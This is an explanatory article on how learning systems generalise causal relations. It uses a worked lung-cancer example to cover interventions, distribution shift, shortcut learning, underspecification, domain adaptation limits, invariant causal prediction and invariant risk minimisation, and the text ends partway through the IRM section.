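# How learning systems generalise causal relations: inductive biases and their role in decisions

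## Causal models, distribution shift and inductive bias

A machine-learning algorithm uses records of past cases to produce a model that predicts one quantity from others, such as a diagnosis from a patient's history. The model can predict accurately without representing which quantities cause which, because correlation is enough for prediction as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Problems arise when the source changes or when someone uses the prediction to decide what to do. The study of how learning systems generalise causal relations deals with both situations. It borrows much of its vocabulary from causal inference, which Wang, Richardson and Robins define in *Causal Inference* (2025) as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the graphical form of that vocabulary in the 1980s, and economists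 and psychologists have since adopted it, as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen recount in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026).

A lung cancer example from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) is enough to define the terms. Smoking raises the risk of the disease, the disease typically causes marked weight loss, and age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status complicate the link between smoking and cancer. If we keep only one of those complications, work in a dusty trade, the example has four yes-or-no variables: dusty work (z), smoking (x), lung cancer (y) and weight loss (w).

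### Graphs and mechanisms

A causal model consists of a graph and a set of mechanisms. An arrow in the graph means that one variable directly affects another. Here the arrows run from dusty work to smoking (suppose that workmates pass on the habit), from dusty work to cancer, from smoking to cancer, and from cancer to weight loss. The variables with arrows into y are the parents of y. The direction of an arrow matters. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that cigarettes may raise the risk of bladder cancer, but people who develop the cancer do not thereby become smokers. Missing arrows are assumptions too. Leaving out an arrow from smoking to weight loss makes the simplifying assumption that smoking affects weight only through cancer. The graph cannot contain loops. If a real system has feedback, modellers usually give each variable a time index and let this year's value affect next year's.

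A mechanism is the rule that generates a variable from its parents. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write it as xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the parents and uᵢ for everything else that moves the variable. They take the u terms to be independent of one another; if two of them moved together, the graph would be missing a common cause. Averaging over uᵢ turns each mechanism into a conditional probability, and the probability of any full set of values is the product of these:

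P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

For the clinic this comes to

P(z, x, y, w) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z) · P(w | y).

Probability theory allows other ways to split up the same distribution, such as starting with P(w) and working backwards. These are equally correct mathematically, but only the causal one has one factor for each mechanism.

The numbers in this example are invented. Half the population works in dusty trades. Of these people, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The risk of cancer is 2% for people with neither exposure, 6% for those who only smoke, 12% for those who only breathe dust and 16% for those who do both. Weight loss occurs in 60% of people with cancer and 10% of people without it.

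### Seeing and doing

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the variable's usual mechanism and leaves the others as they were. In the graph, this means cutting the arrows into X, which Pearl calls graph surgery. In the formula, it means deleting one factor, a rule that Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state as the truncated factorisation. If a government could make everyone smoke, or nobody, then P(x | z) would drop out:

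P(z, y, w | do(x)) = P(z) · P(y | x, z) · P(w | y).

Dusty work is a confounder here because it is a common cause of smoking and cancer. As a result, the cancer risk among people who happen to smoke, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs from the risk if everyone smoked, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). The formulas differ only in their weights. The first uses the share of smokers who do dusty work, which is 80%, and the second uses the share of the whole population, which is 50%.

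| | Cancer risk among people observed in this group | Cancer risk if everyone were put in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 14% | 11% |
| Non-smokers | 4% | 7% |

The observed gap is 10 percentage points and the causal effect is 4. Dust accounts for the other 6.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an apparent effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among treated patients 74% survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were already resistant. Giving the drug to everyone would lower the survival rate to 25%, from 40% if no one took it.

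Unlike changing a cause, changing an effect of the outcome leaves the outcome as it was. In the clinic, 9% of people have cancer, compared with about 37% of those who have lost weight, so weight loss is a useful sign of cancer. But if the whole population lost weight by dieting, the cancer rate would stay at 9%, because no arrow leads from weight loss to cancer in the causal model. Machine-learning researchers call a feature that is an effect of the outcome anti-causal.

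Real interventions seldom fix a variable's value, as do(x) does. A tobacco tax, for example, changes how likely people are to smoke without fixing anyone's behaviour. A soft intervention like this replaces P(x | z) with a new P′(x | z) and, as with do(x), leaves the other factors unchanged.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about a system into three levels. Questions of association, P(y | x), ask what one observation reveals about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Questions of intervention, P(y | do(x)), ask what an action would cause, such as what would happen if the state banned cigarettes. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case under different circumstances, such as whether a patient who smoked and has cancer would be healthy if she had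 never smoked. Information from one level can answer questions at that level and below it, but not above, so even a perfect trial can't answer counterfactual questions. In a drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug. They can calculate this only because they specified every mechanism themselves, since no experimenter could go back and give those patients the drug.

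### Environments and shifts

An environment, or domain, is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital or a year. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Schölkopf and colleagues regard every real-world distribution as a product of mechanisms, so on their view a shift always comes from a change in at least one of them. This description is useful because the predictions that still hold after a shift depend on which mechanisms changed.

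When models fitted to the lung clinic's data are used in a town with no dusty trades, only one mechanism, P(z), has changed. A model that uses both dusty work and smoking still correctly predicts a risk of 6% for smokers and 2% for everyone else. A model that uses only weight loss still predicts 37% for people who have lost weight, although the true figure is about 15% because cancer is rarer in this town. A model that uses only smoking predicts 14% for smokers, when the true figure is 6%. Smoking does cause the disease in this example, but the model fails because it omits the confounder, so its figure for smokers includes the effect of the clinic's smokers' exposure to dust.

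Other problems arise when a symptom becomes more or less common among people with the disease. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes rules under which doctors screen people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and test others only if they come in with symptoms. Screening plausibly finds some tumours before the patient has lost any weight. Suppose that the share of cancer patients with weight loss falls from 60% to 20%. Then the risk of cancer for someone who has lost weight drops from 37% to about 17%, and the risk for someone who has not rises from about 4% to 8%. A model trained before screening would now underestimate the risk for the 80% of cancer patients who have not lost weight.

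The standard names for shifts are older than this way of looking at them, and refer to the features f that a model takes as input and the outcome y that it predicts.

| Name | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each combination of features is | The probability of the outcome given the features | The town without dusty trades, for a model that reads dusty work and smoking |
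| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The distribution of the features given the outcome | The same town, for a model that reads weight loss |
| Concept shift | The probability of the outcome given the features | Possibly the distribution of the features | Pathologists adopt a wider definition of cancer |

So the same event can be a covariate shift for one model and a label shift for another. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) restricts covariate shift to tasks in which the features cause the outcome, and the town example shows why this restriction makes sense. The term "concept shift" is used in different ways. Read literally, its definition also covers label shift, because a change in prevalence changes how strongly a symptom indicates disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reserves the term for changes in diagnostic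 criteria, guidelines or the definition of the outcome, and classifies a change in how a disease shows itself, as in the screening example, as conditional shift.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain that, for models that read scans, the remedy depends on the kind of shift. If only the mix of patients has changed and the features cause the outcome, a well-fitted predictor needs no correction, provided that its training data covered the kinds of patient it is now used on. If prevalence has changed and the new prevalence is known, say from an epidemiological study, Bayes' rule corrects the predictions; in the town it turns 37% into 15%. In their view, correcting for a change in labelling policy or in the way a disease appears in the body requires relabelling data or making strong assumptions about the change. Choosing a remedy therefore requires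 identifying the kind of shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) present a method that distinguishes prevalence shift from covariate shift without labels for the new images, and report that it works on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

Richens and Everitt name two kinds of distribution shift that interventions do not naturally represent: changes in which variables exist, and selection bias. Castro and colleagues give an example of selection bias. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results under-represents harmless-looking lesions, even though nothing about skin or cancer has changed.

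### Training and inductive bias

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The algorithm pools the training records and looks for the model with the lowest average error on them. It makes no distinction between causes and effects. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* works through a case with one cause a of an outcome s and one effect b, all continuous and with Gaussian noise. The best predictor of s is

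ŝ = [σ_b² / (σ_s² + σ_b²)] · a + [σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_b²)] · b,

where σ_s² is the noise in the outcome given its cause and σ_b² the noise in the effect given the outcome. If the outcome is nine times as noisy as the effect, the effect gets a weight of 0.9 and the cause 0.1. As the effect becomes an exact copy of the outcome, the weight on the cause goes to zero. This is the right answer for as long as the environment stays put. It is a poor one if the mechanism behind b changes, as it did for weight loss under screening. A feature that predicts well in training through a relation that need not hold elsewhere is a shortcut. The chapter's own illustration is an image classifier that recognises cows by the pasture behind them and struggles with a cow on a beach.

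Different models may fit the same training data perfectly. For example, a set of twenty patient records might show that every smoker has lost weight and has cancer, and that no non-smoker has either. "Smokers have cancer" fits all twenty records, and so does "people who have lost weight have cancer". The two rules give different predictions for a smoker whose weight is stable, but the records contain no such person. The trained model's prediction for her therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is any assumption, built in or learned, that makes it favour one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, connect the need for inductive bias to the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem implies that an algorithm that generalises better on some distributions must do worse on others,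 so no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem.

Inductive biases can come from the architecture, the objective, the optimisation method and the training data. A convolutional network applies the same filters across an image, so it treats a shadow in the left lung much like one in the right. A designer can add a penalty to the objective alongside the average error, for instance on large weights. The optimisation method can add a preference that nobody intended. Training a network on the same scan at several brightness levels, with the same label, teaches it to ignore brightness.

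Whether a bias helps can depend on causal direction. Pre-training on unlabelled scans relies on the distribution of scans containing information about how scans relate to diagnoses. Castro and colleagues argue that this can hold where the disease causes the image, as when a photograph shows a skin lesion that a biopsy has confirmed is melanoma. When a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the image causes the label, and in theory unlabelled scans contain no information about how the radiologist decides where to draw the outline. Castro and colleagues add that unlabelled data may still help stabilise an imperfect model in practice, and they call for experiments.

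Explicit causal assumptions are another kind of inductive bias. An expert can supply the whole causal graph. Goyal and Bengio propose a weaker assumption for deep learning, that changes in distribution come from interventions on a few variables at a time. They also describe inductive biases in general as "training data in disguise", because a learner with weak assumptions can often make up for them with more examples. More examples can replace assumptions when the task is prediction within one environment, but more data from that environment may not help determine causal direction.

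A hospital that installs the cancer model needs to know whether its relations will hold at the next site and in the next year. A health minister with the same figures wants to know how many cancers a smoking ban would prevent. The hospital's question is whether a learned relation survives a shift, the minister's is whether it supports an action, and the answers can differ for the same variable. Smoking causes cancer in the example, so a ban would prevent some cases, but the model that used only smoking as an input failed in the first town without dusty trades.

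## Why training data leave the causal structure open

The lung example came with its causal graph, but a learning algorithm has only the records. Three problems can keep it from predicting correctly after a shift or an action. First, several causal models can generate exactly the same data. Second, training may produce a predictor that fits the data but relies on the wrong features. Third, the model may later be used on kinds of cases that the data never contained. More records of the same kind solve none of these problems, though records of new kinds of cases can help with the last two.

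### Several causal models for one dataset

Suppose X and Y are jointly Gaussian, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. These facts fix the joint distribution, but at least three causal models can generate it. In the table, H is a hidden variable, and H and the n terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Causal model | Mechanisms | Mean of Y after do(X = 1) | Mean of X after do(Y = 1) |
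|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X := n₁, Y := 0.8X + 0.6n₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y causes X | Y := n₁, X := 0.8Y + 0.6n₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| H causes both | X := √0.8 H + √0.2 n₁, Y := √0.8 H + √0.2 n₂ | 0 | 0 |

All three models predict 0.8 for Y when someone only observes X = 1. They differ only in what they predict when someone sets X, so more paired observations would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Combining the models leaves even more possibilities open. If X affects Y and a hidden cause also affects both, a direct effect of any size, even a negative one, fits the data because the hidden cause can account for the difference between that effect and the observed association.

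With more variables, the data can rule out some graphs, because missing arrows imply independences. In the clinic, smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have lost weight, but this difference disappears among people with cancer and among people without it. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. This happens exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two variables that have no arrow between them. The clinic's graph is Markov equivalent to seven others. In one of these, weight loss causes cancer, cancer causes smoking, and both cancer and smoking lead people into dusty work. That graph is absurd, but it can reproduce every probability in the example.

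A small change to the example would remove the ambiguity. Suppose workmates did not pass on the smoking habit, so that half the people in every trade smoked. Smoking and dusty work would then be independent in the population but not among cancer patients, where 75% of those who had never breathed dust would smoke, compared with 57% of those who had. Only a collider produces this pattern, so the arrows linking smoking and dusty work to cancer must both point into cancer. The arrow between cancer and weight loss must then point to weight loss, because otherwise weight loss would be independent of dusty work, and it isn't. The independences now determine the whole graph, provided there are no hidden common causes and the graph is faithful, meaning no independence arises from effects that happen to cancel out. Bareinboim and colleagues note that assumptions like faithfulness often let researchers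 recover parts of a graph from observational data.

The same authors prove a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, for acyclic models with finitely many variables and values. In a given model, a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy (association, intervention, counterfactuals) "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that matches it on the lower level also matches it on the higher. The theorem is that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having one. The counterfactual level does collapse to the interventional level in some models. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies it, experiments determine every counterfactual. But the interventional level never collapses to the associational level, because for every causal model there is another with the same observational probabilities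 and different effects of interventions. Where the variables depend on one another, one way to build this other model is to have a single hidden variable cause all of them, much as H does in the table.

Zero correlation also leaves the causal structure open. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients receive a treatment, half of all patients recover, and recovery is equally common with and without treatment. These data could arise if the treatment had no effect, but also if a quarter of the patients would recover only with treatment and none of them received it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

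Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. Hypotheses that data can verify correspond to open sets, and a meager set in this kind of space contains no open set, so no amount of data could confirm that a system belongs to it. The two theorems make precise the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out", which Bareinboim and colleagues quote, but they do not rule out causal inference in general.

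A little causal information can be enough to rule out some structures. If X comes before Y in time, Y cannot cause X, though a hidden common cause remains possible. An experiment that sets X at random distinguishes the first model in the table from the other two, and a second experiment that sets Y at random distinguishes those two from each other. Data from several environments can also help if some mechanisms differ between them.

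Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can identify the causal direction without an experiment. If the equation is still Y := 0.8X + 0.6n₂, but X and the noise are uniform instead of Gaussian, the spread of Y is the same at every value of X, while the spread of X varies with Y. When Y takes its largest possible value, X must be at its maximum too, but when Y is 0, X can lie anywhere in a wide range. So if we assume a linear mechanism with independent noise and no hidden common cause, only "X causes Y" fits. If the variables are Gaussian, such a model fits equally well in both directions. A curved mechanism with additive noise usually makes the direction identifiable as well, even when the noise is Gaussian. An analyst can check whether variables are Gaussian, but usually needs knowledge of the subject to rule out a hidden common cause.

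### Which predictor training returns

Many tasks do not require knowledge of causal effects. A model that reads chest X-rays has to recognise pneumonia, and the image may contain everything it needs. Training can still produce a model that relies on something else. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was similarly responding to subtle cues from the people watching, as *GridVQA-X* (2026) recounts. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) gave the machine-learning version its usual name, shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) summarises their point that many predictors may do well on new cases from the training distribution while only some of them solve the intended problem.

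Simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to favour features that are easy to represent, partly determines which of these predictors a network learns. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks relied on the digit alone. A plausible explanation is that the network fits the easy feature first, and once its errors are small, further training does little to teach it the harder one. The bias helps when the cause is the simpler feature, but it hurts when a non-causal feature is simpler, as when a hospital's marker on an X-ray is easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lung.

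D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that look like shortcut learning. In one, structural failure, the best predictor for the training distribution uses the unwanted feature. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse in testing. But the ink would be missing in a clinic where doctors consulted the model before making their own judgement. Two networks trained in the same way should share this defect.

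A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a neural network's initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same models while varying only such details, then compared them on stress tests, which measure performance on particular subgroups, shifted data or deliberately altered inputs. Models with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests in every area they examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

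The distinction matters in practice because the remedies can affect accuracy differently. Removing the ink lowers the score on the training distribution. When the problem is underspecification, some predictor with the desired behaviour may score just as well, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering training towards it need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The twenty patient records in which every smoker had also lost weight were a small example of underspecification.

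Correlations can still mislead models trained on a large part of the internet, even though there is a photograph of almost anything somewhere online. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In a typical case, a model takes a person's umbrella as evidence of rain, although the day is sunny. For each case the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models, and then tested 15 models on them.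 Five of those models are shown here.

| Model | Original images with a misleading feature | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

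No model scored above 37.9% on the original images. The selection explains GPT-4o's score, because the set consists of questions it got wrong, but it explains less about the other models' scores. If the questions were merely hard, scores would move towards the 40.7% expected from guessing. Scores well below that suggest that models from different companies chose the same wrong answers. If so, the cause is more likely to be something their training data share than chance effects in one training run. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

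Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. In a separate run, warning them about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Further training helped much more. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B on generated images for some of the correlations, its accuracy on correlations left out of that training rose from 41.6% to 80%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

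Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that its ordinary performance had depended partly on shortcuts. But the tempting answer was wrong in every one of these training images, so the model may instead have learned to avoid it, which would also hurt performance on ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary questions reduced the trade-off, and the model scored 71.2% on the unseen correlations and 64.7% on ordinary questions. Both explanations fit this result. A better test would include images in which the umbrella and the rain do go together.

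### Cases outside the training data

Even with the correct causal graph, we can't determine effects from the data alone at values the data don't cover. If X in the Gaussian example never went above 3, we could learn little from the records about do(X = 10), although we knew that X causes Y. A straight line and a curve that agree up to 3 can differ greatly at 10.

Training data can lack a combination of values even when each value is common. Suppose that nobody in the clinic's records both smoked and breathed dust, and that the records show a cancer risk of 2% with neither exposure, 6% with smoking alone and 12% with dust alone. The risk with both is 16% if the extra risks add up, but 36% if they multiply. The causal graph is the same in either case, so predicting the risk requires an assumption about the mechanism. Missing combinations also matter for large models. *Impact of Pretraining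 Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how often concepts appeared together in the training data of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and CLIP's accuracy on those combinations. The tests relied partly on generated images, which may be poor for unusual combinations.

Unlabelled cases from the new environment fill the gap only under further assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that has these cases and labelled ones from the old environment. They considered three assumptions. The first is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the labelling rule does not. The second is that the unlabelled cases from the two environments look alike, as measured by the kinds of classifier the learner uses. The third is that a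 single classifier of this kind is accurate in both environments. The last two together are enough for learning to succeed. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough, whatever the algorithm and however large the samples.

Their construction for similar cases uses a long row of closely spaced, numbered points. The old environment contains the odd points, all labelled 0. The new one contains the even points, which are all labelled 0 in one version and all labelled 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no point occurs in both environments, and a classifier that only checks which side of a cut-off a point falls on can hardly tell the environments apart. The learner receives the same data in both versions, so its error rates in the two add up to 100%. In at least one version, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the cases wrong.

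Real labels rarely alternate like this, so it is reasonable to assume that neighbouring points have similar labels. This is an extra assumption linking the environments, and the theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary. Ben-David and colleagues add that in realistic problems exactly the same case seldom appears twice, so the covariate shift assumption alone excludes very little. They also examine a popular remedy, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new environment. In two tasks with identical training data, it lowers the error from near 100% to near zero in one and raises it from near zero to near 100% in the other.

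Training data can rule out some answers without determining a unique one. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) imagines panels of people who answer moral questions and choose which ones to answer. The share who answer yes to a question depends on who responds and on how people with their values answer it. The records contain only the resulting share, which many combinations of these two factors could produce. A new panel has a different mix of people, so the old share may be wrong for it. But if people with the same values still answer the same way, the old data narrow down the possible shares for the new panel, though not to a single value.

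Data from the new environment may also cover different variables. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) calls success in this situation out-of-variable generalisation. It is easy when we know the graph and each variable appears together with its parents in at least one dataset. For the lung clinic, one survey could cover smoking and dusty work, a second smoking, dusty work and cancer, and a third cancer and weight loss. If the mechanisms are the same in all three, we can estimate each variable's distribution given its parents separately, then multiply these distributions to get the joint distribution.

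In the harder case, no dataset contains the outcome together with all its parents. Guo and colleagues describe a hospital lab that records patients' lifestyle, blood tests and disease, and a research lab that records blood tests and genomic data but not disease. The research lab wants to predict disease from blood tests and genomic data. The hospital's data require the two labs' predictions to have the same average for each blood result. Guo and colleagues prove that this constraint isn't enough to determine the research lab's predictor, because two predictors can both satisfy it and still be arbitrarily far apart.

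They then show how causal assumptions can supply what is missing. Treat the disease as a numerical score y, and assume that lifestyle, blood and a genomic score g are independent causes of it, with Gaussian noise ε added on top. The hospital can fit a predictor f from lifestyle and blood. If y depends linearly on g, the error that remains is

y − f = s · (g − μ) + ε,

where μ is the mean of g and s is its effect on a patient with that lifestyle and blood result. The hospital never measured g, but its influence is still present in the errors. Cubing both sides and averaging removes every term that contains the noise, because the noise is symmetric around zero:

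E[(y − f)³] = s³ · E[(g − μ)³].

The hospital can calculate the left-hand side and the research lab can calculate E[(g − μ)³]. If these are 16 and 2, then s³ = 8, so each unit of the genomic score adds 2 to the disease score. The research lab can then average f over lifestyles and add the genomic effect. This method works only if g has a lopsided distribution. If g were Gaussian, both sides would be zero and we couldn't use the errors to find s in this way, much as we couldn't find the direction of the arrow between X and Y when the variables were Gaussian.

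Guo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with skewed inputs. When the outcome was a weighted sum of its causes, the method's mean squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.31 for a predictor trained on complete data and 0.52 for one that ignored the unseen cause. When the outcome also depended on the square of the unseen cause, which violates the linearity assumption, the method's error was 0.67, compared with 0.18 for the predictor trained on complete data and 1.46 for the one that ignored the unseen cause. They describe the work as a proof of concept and do not claim that the method is robust on real problems. The method also outperformed training directly on complete records from the new environment until about 100 such records were available. A research lab that can follow up a few hundred patients may therefore do better to collect the missing outcomes than to rely on the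 method's assumptions.

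## Looking for relations that hold in every training environment

It is hard to tell from one environment's records which relations will fail elsewhere, but comparing records from several environments can help. Suppose weight loss is a strong sign of cancer at one hospital and a weak one at another, while people with the same exposure to smoke and dust run the same risk at both. Exposure then looks like the safer basis for predictions at a third hospital. A learner that prefers such stable relations has an inductive bias towards invariance. ERM lacks this bias because it ignores where each record came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets had similar mixes, which discarded information about what stays the same from one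 writer to the next.

### Why causes are the safe features

If a change of environment does not alter the mechanism that produces Y, the probability of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, however the other variables change.

A chain of three variables, adapted from an example in Arjovsky and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 at each step:

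X₁ := n₁, Y := X₁ + n₂, X₂ := Y + n₃.

The best predictor of Y from both features is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The best predictor from the cause alone is X₁ itself, with an error of 1. ERM therefore uses both features. The table shows how the two predictors perform, without retraining, after the mechanism of X₂ changes.

| Mechanism of X₂ in the new environment | Error using both features | Error using the cause alone |
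|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 1 |
| The sign flips: X₂ := −Y + n₃ | 3.5 | 1 |
| The noise n₃ has variance v | 0.25(1 + v) | 1 |
| Someone fixes X₂ at 10 | 26.25 | 1 |

The third row shows that using an effect can sometimes help. If noise grows only in X₂, the cause alone does better than both features once v exceeds 3. A designer who expects the noise to double at most should keep both features.

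However, the predictor that uses only the cause is minimax, meaning that its maximum error across all possible environments is as low as any predictor can achieve. Suppose that in one environment a random number generator sets X₂. X₂ then carries no information about Y, so no predictor can have an error below 1, the variance of Y's own noise, in that environment. Every predictor's maximum error is therefore at least 1, and the predictor that uses only the cause has an error of exactly 1 in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues state the result for causal models in general and allow the amount of noise in Y to vary within a finite range.

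The guarantee assumes that the features include every direct cause of Y. The model that used only smoking left one out, which is why it failed in the town without dusty trades. The guarantee also assumes that Y's own mechanism stays the same, so it offers no protection when pathologists adopt a wider definition of cancer. Finally, it covers every other change, however unlikely. In the chain, protecting against a random number generator doubles the error wherever X₂ behaves normally. An analyst who knows which mechanisms can change, and can mark them on a causal diagram, may not have to accept such a large increase in error.

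### Testing every set of features

To use this guarantee, a learner must find out which features cause Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose a method that needs only records labelled by environment, not a causal graph. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, it tests whether the relation between that subset and Y is the same in all environments. It then returns the features that appear in every subset that passed.

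Suppose X₁ in the chain has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B, and nothing else differs. With unlimited data, the tests would give these results.

| Features | Best predictor and error in A | Best predictor and error in B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | No |
| X₁ | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂, error 0.67 | 0.83X₂, error 0.83 | No |
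| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, error 0.5 | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, error 0.5 | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and X₁ is the only feature they share, so the method correctly returns X₁. The last row shows why the method takes the intersection. A predictor that uses both features is invariant across these two environments because neither environment disturbs X₂, but it would fail in a third environment where X₂ changed sign.

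If B differed from A only in the sign of X₂, the method would return nothing. The distribution of Y would be the same in both environments, so the empty set and {X₁} would both pass, and they have no feature in common. The method also returns nothing when there is only one environment. These empty answers are the downside of a guarantee against false claims. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every feature the method returns is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets can contain only direct causes. Peters and colleagues don't need to assume faithfulness, or to know what made the environments differ, as long as nothing intervened on Y.

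They suggest two ways to run the tests. One compares the regression coefficients between environments. The other fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. In records from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. For this target, the method therefore returns either YPL273W or nothing, depending on whether some subset without YPL273W also passes.

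The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so twenty features require about a million tests. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, and that the noise in Y is the same in every environment. In the original version of Arjovsky and colleagues' chain, the noise in Y varies between environments, so a test on prediction errors would reject even the true cause. The method also needs a list of candidate causes, which is its most serious limit for machine learning. No subset of the pixels in an X-ray directly causes a diagnosis the way smoking causes cancer.

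### Building invariance into training

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, is the attempt by Arjovsky and colleagues to learn the features and the invariant predictor together. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average error, or risk, in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every training environment.

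If Φ retains a misleading background colour, the best use of that colour differs between environments, so no single w satisfies the condition. The learner has to drop the colour even though this raises its training error.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a second optimisation problem inside the first. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1]² } over Φ.

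The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets how strongly the objective penalises violations, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

Suppose the training environments are two versions of the chain in which the noise in X₂ has variance 1 and 3. With equal numbers of records from each, ERM returns (2/3)X₁ + (1/3)X₂, which has errors of 0.56 and 0.78. Scaling this predictor up slightly would reduce its error in the first environment, and scaling it down slightly would reduce its error in the second, so it incurs a penalty of about 0.1λ. The predictor X₁ has an error of 1 in both environments and no penalty, so its total of error and penalty is lower once λ exceeds 6.75. The only other linear predictor with no penalty in either environment is the constant 0, which has a larger error.

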